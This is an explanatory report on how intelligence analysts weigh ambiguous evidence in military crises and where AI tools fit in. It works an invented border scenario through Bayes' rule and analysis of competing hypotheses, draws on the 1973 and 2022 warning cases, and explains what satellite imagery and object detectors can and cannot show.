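# AI Support for Human Judgement in Ambiguous Military Crises

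## What a military crisis assessment is and which AI tools are used in it

A military crisis assessment is a judgement, made under time pressure, of what another state's forces are doing, why, and what may follow. Governments need one when troops gather near a border, a fleet leaves port without notice, or radar picks up unexpected aircraft. Intelligence staff make the assessment, and commanders or political leaders usually act on it before the evidence is conclusive. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts a success and a failure. American and British intelligence services warned their governments of Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine about three months ahead. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence had abundant evidence of Egypt's preparations to attack but mistook them for a yearly exercise.

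Armed forces have used computers in crisis assessment for decades. More recently, they have added AI tools that find vehicles in satellite images, rank incoming reports, draft summaries and simulate possible moves.

### The border example

The border example is an invented case that illustrates the problem on a small scale. Northland announces a ten-day military exercise and moves three brigades of a few thousand soldiers each to within 40 km of Southland. Satellite images show the vehicles, and one source reports that blood supplies are moving forward. An intercepted order could be part of a drill. A team of analysts in a state allied to Southland has 36 hours to advise its leader.

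The team works with three hypotheses. "Exercise" means that Northland is doing what it announced and the brigades will go home. "Pressure" means that Northland wants Southland to see the brigades and concede something, and has no plan to fight. "Attack" means that the exercise is cover for an invasion. These hypotheses overlap, because a leader who sent the brigades to apply pressure can order them across the border a week later.

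### From sensor to decision

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2023), the main British doctrine on the subject, divides the work into four functions: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. Staff carry them out at the same time, and each informs the others.

Direction starts with the leader or commander, who decides which questions matter. A bad question at this stage undermines every later step, even if the collection is good. "Will Northland attack?" can't be answered by direct observation, so the intelligence staff break it into questions that can, such as whether the brigades have brought bridging equipment or fuel for much longer than ten days. They also choose indicators, which are observable events that analysts have agreed in advance to watch for because they may precede an attack. Colin Powell,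 the senior US military officer when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, named three: artillery moving forward, new communications lines, and stocks of fuel and ammunition.

Collection managers then decide which sensor or source to use, weighing the deadline, the weather and the risk to the source. Satellites, radars, intercepted communications, human agents and public material such as news and social media all contribute, but none gives a complete picture.

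Incoming reports go to a watch officer, one of a team working in shifts around the clock. A job notice for the watch at the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) listed the duties as monitoring, sorting and prioritising message traffic, and drafting alerts. The watch officer judges urgency and decides whom to tell, which can matter a great deal. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, radars on Oahu picked up a group of approaching aircraft. The lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. As Copple notes, he did not radio the aircraft to check.

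A single-source analyst specialises in one kind of material, such as imagery or intercepted signals, and judges what each item shows and how far to trust it. The analyst might have to decide whether the shapes in the picture are tanks or trucks, or what a piece of military jargon means in the intercepted order. The UK Ministry of Defence tells analysts to rate the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information separately, since a reliable source can be mistaken or come under hostile control, and an unreliable one is occasionally right. For the blood report, someone has to ask how the source could have known. The single-source analyst decides what to report and with what caveats, but does not judge whether Northland will attack.

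The all-source analyst makes that judgement by comparing all the information and looking for agreement and contradiction. Two matching reports may have the same origin, which intelligence staff call circular reporting. The analyst judges how well each hypothesis fits, identifies the gaps, and attaches a probability (how likely the event is) and a level of confidence (how well founded the estimate is). In Britain, Cabinet Office staff draft national assessments and agree the content with collectors, policy officials and other experts. In a deployed headquarters, the commander's chief intelligence officer helps decide what the assessment says and presents it.

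The commander or political leader holds decision authority, the power and responsibility to choose a course of action. Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, wrote that it is for policymakers to decide whether and how to act, while analysts describe how the threat is changing and help evaluate the options. In practice, the two roles overlap. Leaders read raw reports and form their own theories, and British doctrine warns commanders against becoming "their own chief analyst". Analysts also influence the decision slightly when they choose one adjective over another.

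A sound assessment may not lead to an effective response. Copple borrows a four-step sequence from the scholar Thomas Mahnken: sensors detect the enemy's action or miss it, analysts read it correctly or misread it, leaders act or hold back, and the action they choose helps or fails. Davis explains that leaders may not act even when analysts are convinced and right, because they have other demands on their attention, they remember earlier warnings that proved false, and precautions are expensive.

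### Why the evidence stays ambiguous

Sometimes information is missing because cloud covers the assembly area or nobody pointed a satellite at it. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence as it sailed for Hawaii in 1941, and Lieutenant Commander Layton, a US Navy intelligence officer, assumed from the lack of traffic that the carriers were still in home waters. The obvious remedy is to collect more information, if there is time.

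Conflicting information is a different problem, because the team has the reports but they support different conclusions. In the border example, the blood supplies suggest preparation for casualties, while the intercepted order reads like training. Both reports may be accurate, since armies practise medical supply and units preparing for war still send routine orders. It helps to compare the reports and patiently check each source. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions analysts against discarding a report merely because it disagrees with the rest.

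Adversaries may also use deception, which British doctrine sums up as "hide the real and show the false". Egypt did both before the 1973 war. From the late 1960s it held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. About a week before the war it mobilised four divisions of reservists, apparently for that year's exercise, and it later announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Collecting more information is less useful against deception, since some of it may be planted. Agreement between sources is not proof either, because deception planners know that analysts trust corroboration and plan to fool several sources at once.

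Intelligence collection cannot reveal an intention that the other side has not yet formed. Northland's leader may have moved the brigades to see how Southland and its allies react, and may not decide what to do until next week. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares this uncertainty to a coin toss, where enough throws will establish that the coin is fair but won't help predict the next throw. An honest assessment would report that the decision is probably still open and name what might influence it, including whatever the allied leader does on receiving the assessment.

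### Capability, intention and warning

Capability is what a force can do, and intention is what its leaders mean to do with it. Analysts can count much of a force's capability, such as brigades, fuel trucks and bridges. They mostly have to infer intention, and they may be tempted to infer it directly from these counts.

Israeli intelligence did a version of this in 1973. It relied on an informal checklist that insiders called "the Concept". According to the checklist, Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs of an opening bombing campaign. Egyptian planners had abandoned that campaign because they thought they would lose too much in it. They intended to cross the canal with ground forces instead, and this plan did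 not require the weapons Egypt lacked.

In the border example, analysts could easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that three brigades are about to attack because they are able to. The same brigades could also be used for an exercise or to apply pressure. British intelligence staff brief commanders on both the "most likely" and the "most dangerous" course an adversary could take. This is useful here because an exercise could be the most likely explanation while an attack remained the most dangerous one for Southland to miss.

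Warning means telling a decision-maker about a possible threat early enough to act on it. Davis distinguishes strategic warning from tactical warning. Strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a threat, well before there are signs of any particular attack, and helps a government decide how prepared to be. A paper written a year earlier on Northland's growing willingness to use force would be an example. Tactical warning covers who will strike, where, when and how in a specific incident, such as a report that the brigades will cross at dawn on Thursday.

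Copple adds a middle grade, operational or "ambiguous" warning, between strategic and tactical warning, and uses Ukraine to illustrate all three. Russia's public statements and the early intelligence gave strategic warning, the mass movement of troops towards the border gave operational warning, and the field hospitals that appeared near the border on 19 February 2022 gave tactical warning. But usage varies. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes a long-influential American view that warning is a judgement that attack is imminent. On that view, intelligence should be most definite in the last days or hours.

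Copple thinks this expectation is dangerous, and Israel's experience in 1973 supports that view. Israel had counted on 48 hours of clear notice to mobilise its reserves, but it began a partial call-up on the morning of the attack. Copple wants military planners to act on ambiguous warning. Davis focuses on preparation, citing the argument that a prepared government with no notice of a specific attack limits the damage better than a warned but unprepared one. He concedes that this means paying for defences against attacks that may never come.

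The team advising Southland's ally is stuck in the middle grade. The blood supplies in its case are the same sort of sign as the Russian field hospitals, but in 2022 analysts had months of other evidence to help them interpret the hospitals.

### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. The term is older than current AI tools and covers much more than them. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, include programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a fixed formula. Such rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input. Learning systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to trace how they reach an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang sort AI systems by purpose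 into those that describe a situation, predict what comes next, or recommend an action. They are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, when it can equally reduce the person's role.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define AI decision support systems by six functions. The software takes in all kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common picture, and exchanges data with other military systems. Automating steps after a decision goes well beyond giving advice. These systems are now ordinary equipment in the US military. By early 2026, every combatant command (the top level of operational headquarters) had licences for the Maven Smart System. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the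 Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such systems.

Four types of tool matter for crisis assessment. One is image-detection models, which find objects in pictures. Developers typically train such a model on images in which people have marked and labelled the vehicles, and adjust it until its marks match theirs. Given a new image, the model returns boxes, each with a label and a score. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, contrast traditional single-task models like this with later general-purpose models. In the border example, a detector could mark every likely vehicle in the 40 km strip for the imagery analyst to check, but it could not explain why the vehicles were there.

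Alerting and ranking systems sort incoming material by urgency so that people can spend their limited attention on the most urgent items first. The simplest follow written rules, such as raising an alert when more than a set number of vehicles appears near the border. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that expert systems, an older, rule-based form of AI, still have a role. Other systems learn what normal activity looks like, in ship movements for instance, and flag departures from it. Egypt's yearly exercises suggest that a patient adversary can change what these systems treat as normal.

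Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Because that skill is general, one model can translate an intercept, summarise a night's reports, draft a paragraph on each hypothesis or argue against the one the team prefers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, runs a programme called REASON for software that evaluates and challenges analysts' conclusions. Probasco and colleagues worry that general-purpose products that converse like a companion encourage users to give them tasks nobody has tested them on.

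Simulations run a model of a conflict forward from a chosen starting point. Some, such as those of air-to-air engagements, are based on physics. Campaign models cover far more and rely partly on statistical inference. Simulations also provide input to wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions in an invented conflict and face the consequences. Researchers have begun to use language models in this work too. Mishra and colleagues report that a team at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human direction. The border team might use a simulation to explore how Northland could respond if the ally sent aircraft to Southland. The result would depend on the assumptions about Northland that a person or model had put in.

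Vendors often combine several of these families in one product. The leader's briefing screen may then show a detector's boxes, a ranking system's priorities and a language model's text together. The team has to know which tool produced each output before it can check any of them.

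## How analysts weigh ambiguous evidence

The border team's evidence consists of the vehicles in the satellite images, the report about blood supplies and the intercepted order. For each one, the team should ask how much more likely it would be if Northland meant to attack than if it didn't. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't help the team choose between hypotheses, however solid it is. The presence of the three brigades is the most certain fact in the case, but it is nearly useless here because it fits all three hypotheses.

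### Bayes' rule and the border example

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that tells an analyst how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. The odds form is the easiest to use by hand:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds between them unchanged.

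Suppose the team starts with a 10% chance of attack, where "attack" means that the brigades cross the border within two weeks. Ideally this figure comes from a base rate, in this case the share of announced exercises of this size that have ended in invasion. There are few such cases, so the 10% is rough. The team then judges that blood supplies would move forward with probability 0.6 if an attack is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds of attack rise from 1:9 to 6:9, and the chance of attack rises to 40%.

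Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 crises like this one, 10 end in attack, and blood supplies are moved forward in 6 of those. The other 90 end peacefully, and blood supplies are moved forward in 9 of them. So 6 of the 15 crises in which blood supplies are moved forward end in attack, or 40%. An analyst who reports a 60% chance of attack, because blood supplies are moved forward in 60% of attacks, has confused the probability of the evidence given an attack with the probability of an attack given the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, call this the inverse fallacy.

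The team next considers the troop numbers. It estimates a 90% chance of seeing this many troops if an attack is coming and an 80% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, which raises the estimated chance of attack from 40% to about 43%.

A lack of reported activity can also be evidence, but only if someone was watching for it. If collectors had been watching Northland's medical depots and seen nothing move, the relevant probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.9, and the original 10% would fall to about 5%.

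The 40% also depends on the blood really moving, and the team has only a report that it is. Suppose the source reports a movement 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The ratio then drops from 6 to about 2, and the chance of attack falls to 19%. The source's reliability matters about as much here as how strongly moving blood indicates an attack.

"No attack" combines two of the team's hypotheses, exercise and pressure, which are worth separating. Suppose the team began with 60% on exercise and 30% on pressure, and thinks blood would move with probability 0.05 in an exercise and 0.2 in a pressure campaign, for the same weighted average of 0.1. After the report, attack and pressure are at 40% each and exercise is down to 20%. The blood report therefore does more to rule out an innocent exercise than to establish an attack. A leader who wants to frighten Southland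 may well move blood because he expects someone to notice.

### Counting one report twice

With the chance of attack at 40%, a second agency reports that blood supplies are moving forward. Both reports come from the same source, so once the first had arrived, the second was going to arrive whatever Northland intended. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance of attack is still 40%. If the team multiplied the odds by 6 again, it would get odds of 4 to 1 and wrongly raise the chance to 80%.

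Analysts can multiply ratios only if, under a given hypothesis, each item is equally likely to appear whether or not the others do. In real cases, items are often less independent than they are here. For example, two sources in the same medical unit might have heard the same rumour. The second report should then get a ratio between 1 and 6, and the team has to judge where in that range it falls.

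### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Few analysts weigh evidence by multiplying odds. Many learn analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias. This is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for a hypothesis one already prefers. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The US Congress made such structured techniques mandatory in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

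The method has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses. The border team has exercise, pressure and attack.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. Working along each row, rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses.
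5. Add up the negative scores for each hypothesis. The one with the least against it ranks as most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on how one reads a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions, including how the hypotheses compare.
8. Name indicators to watch for that would change the conclusions.

The border team's table might look like this:

| Evidence | Exercise | Pressure | Attack |
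|---|---|---|---|
| Three brigades within 40 km | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blood supplies moving forward | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Intercepted order reads like training | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Total of negative scores | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The analysts remove the brigades from the evidence at step 4. The pressure and attack hypotheses are tied, with the exercise hypothesis behind. At step 6, someone points out that units preparing for war also send routine orders. If that changes attack's score on the routine orders from −1 to 0, attack becomes the sole leading hypothesis.

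The table is useful because it makes the team consider pressure and notice that the brigades prove little. Step 5 is harder to defend because it ignores all the positive scores. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five items of evidence. One hypothesis has four ratings of 2 and a single −2. Its rival has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. ACH ranks the rival higher, although almost no evidence supports it. They suspect that the rule comes from misapplying Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper's point concerned universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but a single awkward fact rarely refutes a claim about what Northland will do next week.

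ACH also does not account for the base rate, and Heuer never precisely defined "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a general feeling that the two go together.

### Does the method improve judgement?

Mandel and colleagues ran the most direct test, on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH, while the other half worked however they liked. Every analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answers with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent.

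The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the control group's by 21. With so few people, that difference could be chance. Random guesses were off by 33, so neither group did very well. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. Analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which characteristics were informative (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the control group), but this did not lead to better estimates.

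Both groups used parts of ACH, which helps explain why they were so similar. In the written work from the same experiment, Dhami et al. (2019) found that 80% of the control group drew up an ACH-style table without being asked, while most of the ACH group ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis.

Other experiments with ACH have also had poor results. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested ACH and a procedure that takes people through Bayes' rule in stages. Neither made people more accurate or helped them handle overlapping evidence. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, which is the 80% mistake from the border example. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

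Real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases built from vague evidence, including phrases such as "highly likely" and informants with graded reliability. The participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers checked whether people's judgements agreed with each other and with their own reading of the evidence. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) gave no advantage on any of these checks.

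Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested only the layout of the table, on 161 university staff and students. With the ACH layout, 62% chose the answer that fits relying on supporting evidence alone, compared with 67% with plain paragraphs and 39% when the table had the hypotheses in rows. They also gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who were starting their training. Two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to prevent, may be less common among analysts than Heuer feared.

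These are small experiments with artificial puzzles, and none involved an opponent planting evidence. They also don't measure whether an ACH table helps a colleague check the reasoning later, which was one of Heuer's reasons for recommending it. But an agency that requires ACH to improve the accuracy of its estimates has very little evidence that it does.

Some simpler methods did help. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from random errors cancelling out, but the averages also ranked the tribes better. Most of the benefit came from going from one analyst to two or three, which a border team could do in an hour. Training in Bayesian reasoning also looks promising. Karvetski and Mandel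 describe an earlier study by Mandel in which only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had just judged more probable. After a short lesson in laying out cases as counts, much like the 100 crises above, 83% did.

### Probability words and confidence

An estimate is not much use if the leader misunderstands it. "There is a serious chance of attack" might mean 20% to the analyst and 70% to the leader. Governments have therefore tied particular words to ranges of probability, a practice known as estimative language. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

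| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
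| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The two scales label the border example differently. A 40% chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A leader could easily react differently to the two phrases, though the estimate is the same. The false 80% would be "highly likely" on the British scale and on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely" on the American one, so one double-counted report is enough to raise an American assessment from "unlikely" to at least "likely".

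The UK government prefers words to figures because few of these judgements rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It also discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but contain none. Some analysts find even seven categories too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official scale, and proposes four broader bands. That might get more analysts to use the scale, though the leader would learn less from each term.

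Confidence is separate from probability. Someone who has tested a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, but someone who gives the same figure for an event in a country they know nothing about should have very little confidence in it. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, if they can, what would reduce it.

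Readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely". ODNI therefore forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The border team could write: "Northland is unlikely to attack in the next two weeks. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends heavily on one source whose access we cannot check." The leader can see from the second sentence that the estimate could change a lot by tomorrow.

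In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Researchers at the National Intelligence University include it among the estimates that gave confidence levels without explaining them. The reforms that followed led to the directive, which has nine standards for analytic work, including ones on the quality of sources, alternative explanations and changes from earlier judgements. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) works out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine. One of the standards requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, state any assumption the argument depends on, and explain what follows if it is wrong. PHIA, the office that sets standards for British analysts, asks for much the same.

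### Israel in 1973

Israeli military intelligence had an assumption of this kind in "the Concept", its checklist of the weapons Egypt would need before going to war. Starting with too low an estimate of the chance of war would not be enough to explain what happened. Even if the Israelis had put it at 1%, one sign as strong as the blood report would have raised it to about 6%, and three independent ones to nearly 70%.

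Israel had many signs of a coming attack in 1973. King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September. Egypt and Syria both massed troops at the front. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of both countries, which was hard to explain if the troops were there only for an exercise. On 5 October, the day before the attack, Israeli military intelligence still rated war as improbable.

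The analysts had found a separate explanation for each sign. They attributed the Egyptian troops to the yearly exercise and the Syrian troops to fear of an Israeli strike, since Israel had shot down Syrian aircraft on 13 September. The Soviet airlift puzzled them, but it could have meant a quarrel between Moscow and its allies. None of these explanations was absurd, but each made the evidence look about as probable without a war as with one, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Multiplying ratios of 1 always gives 1, so an analyst who reasons this way can receive warnings indefinitely without changing the estimate.

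The team can guard against this by deciding in advance which signs would count against its favourite hypothesis, and by keeping a list of the signs it explains away. It should worry if it has explained away five signs for five different reasons, even if each reason is plausible.

At least one Israeli did read the signs correctly. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the papers on. No analytic method helps if superiors hold back dissent or analysts are afraid to voice it. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that American intelligence staff are now learning to keep quiet from firings and withdrawn security clearances.

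### Russia's build-up in 2021–22

In the winter of 2021–22, governments could see the Russian forces around Ukraine in satellite images, many of which were public, but they disagreed about what the forces were for. The United States and Britain concluded that President Putin intended to invade. France and Germany were much more doubtful, and Ukraine's President Zelensky publicly played down the danger in January. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

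General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had judged that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The war has shown that French intelligence was right about the expense, but it wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. American and British officials were right about Russia's intention to invade but badly wrong about capability, as they widely expected Kyiv to fall within days.

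Bayes' rule shows how sensible people could disagree like this. Two governments may agree that a sign is six times as probable before an attack as otherwise. If one initially puts the chance of an attack at 2% because it thinks an invasion would be irrational, it ends up at 11%. If the other starts at 30%, it ends up at 72%. More pictures of tanks won't bring their estimates closer, because tanks are about as likely to appear if Russia is only applying pressure as if it is planning to attack. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, which gave the doubters a recent precedent.

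### Missing information and bad reasoning

Wrong assessments can come from missing information or from bad reasoning, and the remedies differ. If analysts never received the evidence that would have distinguished between the hypotheses, they need better collection or allies who share more. If they had that evidence and misjudged it, collecting more may only give them more to explain away. A rough test is whether a capable outsider given the same file reaches a better answer.

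Israel's failure in 1973 was mostly one of reasoning, as Siman-Tov's papers suggest, but missing information also played a part. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph has described how military intelligence had special listening devices on Egyptian communications lines but did not switch them on in the days when they might have given warning. Senior leaders believed the devices were working and were reassured by the silence, which was not evidence of anything because the devices were off.

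The European misjudgement in 2022 also had mixed causes. Washington did not fully share its intelligence about Russian plans, partly to protect its sources, and some allies remembered Iraq and distrusted what they did receive. This information problem shrank as the attack approached, because the Americans and British released more of their intelligence. The UK government notes that its Defence Intelligence staff published Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces crossed the border. By then the remaining doubters were relying mainly on their view of what a rational leader would do.

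A forecast can seem wrong even when nobody made a mistake. If the border team puts the chance of attack at 40% and the brigades go home, its estimate may have been exactly right. A single case isn't enough to tell, so judging the team's accuracy requires a long record of forecasts with stated probabilities.

### How accurate analysts are

Canadian intelligence analysts have forecast better than famous intelligence failures would suggest. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that both discrimination and calibration were very good. Discrimination is how well the analysts distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Calibration is how closely their estimates matched actual frequencies, such as whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. Senior analysts discriminated better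 than junior ones, and the analysts rarely hedged with estimates near 50%.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They gave likely events probabilities that were too low and unlikely events probabilities that were too high, given how well they could tell the two apart. The underconfidence was greater for difficult forecasts and for those that mattered most to policy. Analysts may reasonably be protecting themselves, since a firm forecast that goes wrong attracts far more blame than a vague one that goes right. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence afterwards by moving the estimates towards 0 or 100%.

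The American evidence is less clear. One study found that the US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, where staff bet on future events, was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Mandel (2019) doubts that the study showed this, although he has recommended combining forecasts in such ways. The reports rarely contained numerical probabilities, so readers had to guess what probabilities the authors meant, and some of the apparent error may have come from their guesses.

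The Canadian results probably overstate how accurate a team with 36 hours to work would be. They come from strategic reports on a wide range of questions, and on many of those nobody was trying to deceive the analysts. A crisis team also has too few cases of its own to learn how underconfident it is. If it used the Canadian results to move its 40% estimate towards one end of the scale, it would be applying a correction based on rather different work.

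## What satellite images can and cannot show

Satellite images are the border team's firmest evidence, but they are easy to overinterpret. An image of the 40 km strip can show that Northland's vehicles are there, but not whether they will cross the border, which is what the allied leader wants to know. An image's usefulness depends on the sensor, when it passed overhead, and how well a person or software interpreted the result.

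### Optical and radar images

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Its resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 cm across. A tank 7 m long and 3.5 m wide fills about 23 by 12 of them, which is enough to tell it from a truck. At 3 m per pixel, which is typical of daily commercial images of most places, the same tank covers only two or three pixels. An analyst could see that a field had filled up but could not identify what was in it.

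Revisit time is the interval between chances to photograph a place. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so a single satellite may need days to get another good view of the same place. Operators shorten the revisit time by flying many satellites. If the border team gets one optical pass each morning, it will get only one or two in its 36 hours, and clouds could block the view every time.

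Orbits are also predictable, so Northland can hide things before a satellite passes. Before India's nuclear tests in May 1998, engineers at the site did much of the work at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place before American satellites came over.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. By combining echoes from many points along its path, a satellite can produce images as sharp as those from an antenna far longer than it could carry, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images are harder to read than photographs. Vehicles appear as bright spots because metal corners bounce the pulse straight back, tall buildings seem to lean towards the satellite, and a moving truck can appear beside its road. Radar also doesn't record colour, so a red cross painted on a tent would not show up.

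Camouflage works against both optical and radar sensors. Crews park vehicles in barns or under trees and drape them with nets, some of which contain metal fibres that scatter radar. Armies also use decoys to make an opponent see weapons that aren't there. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Analysts who suspect a decoy look for signs of real equipment, such as tracks in the ground, fuel trucks nearby or engine heat in an infrared image, though a careful opponent can fake some of these.

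### Objects, activities and intentions

An analyst can use a satellite image to argue that an object is present, that an activity is under way, or that the activity has a particular intention behind it. These claims need different evidence, and a briefing that does not distinguish between them can make a guess about intention seem as certain as a count of tanks.

| Claim in the border example | Type | What the images contribute |
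|---|---|---|
| About 500 armoured vehicles were in the strip on Tuesday morning | Object | Strong support, apart from hidden vehicles and decoys |
| The brigades are moving closer to the border | Activity | Good support if dated images from several passes show it |
| Medical units are preparing for casualties | Activity | Some support if field hospitals appear, but blood inside a truck is invisible |
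| Northland means to attack | Intention | Almost none from the vehicles alone |

Sharper pictures of the same brigades wouldn't raise the likelihood ratio of 1.125, but pictures of something else might be more informative. If few exercises of this kind involve bridging equipment, a row of pontoon sections near a border river would be much stronger evidence of an attack than another hundred tanks.

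Satellite images are often most useful for detecting activity. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, a commercial radar satellite imaged Russian armoured vehicles lined up along a road near Belgorod. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, and his colleagues took this as a sign that the unit was ready to move, because a resting unit would normally be in camp. Early the next morning they noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps in the same area, probably detected from the phones of civilians held up by the column. The image and the map gave them good evidence of activity shortly before the invasion began, but could not by themselves show its purpose.

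### How software finds objects and changes

A satellite image can be tens of thousands of pixels wide, so an object detector first cuts it into overlapping tiles. In each tile, a neural network looks for patterns it learned in training, such as the outline of a turret or the shadow of a gun barrel. It draws a box around each possible object and gives the box a confidence score. The software then removes duplicate boxes, discards those that score below a threshold, and converts the rest to map coordinates.

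A detector's score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the box it has drawn is right only if somebody has checked the detector's calibration. Even then, the check applies only to similar images. A detector trained mostly on tanks in dry fields may do badly with tanks under snow or nets, or with a model of tank missing from its training images.

Change detection software compares two images of the same place. It aligns them so that each pixel covers the same ground, corrects for differences in light, and marks the areas where a large difference remains. Newer systems use a neural network to compare features of the scene, which helps them ignore longer shadows and detect new buildings. Radar can be particularly sensitive to change. If a radar satellite returns to almost exactly the same position, comparing the echoes from both passes can show where tyres have disturbed the soil, even after the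 vehicles have left.

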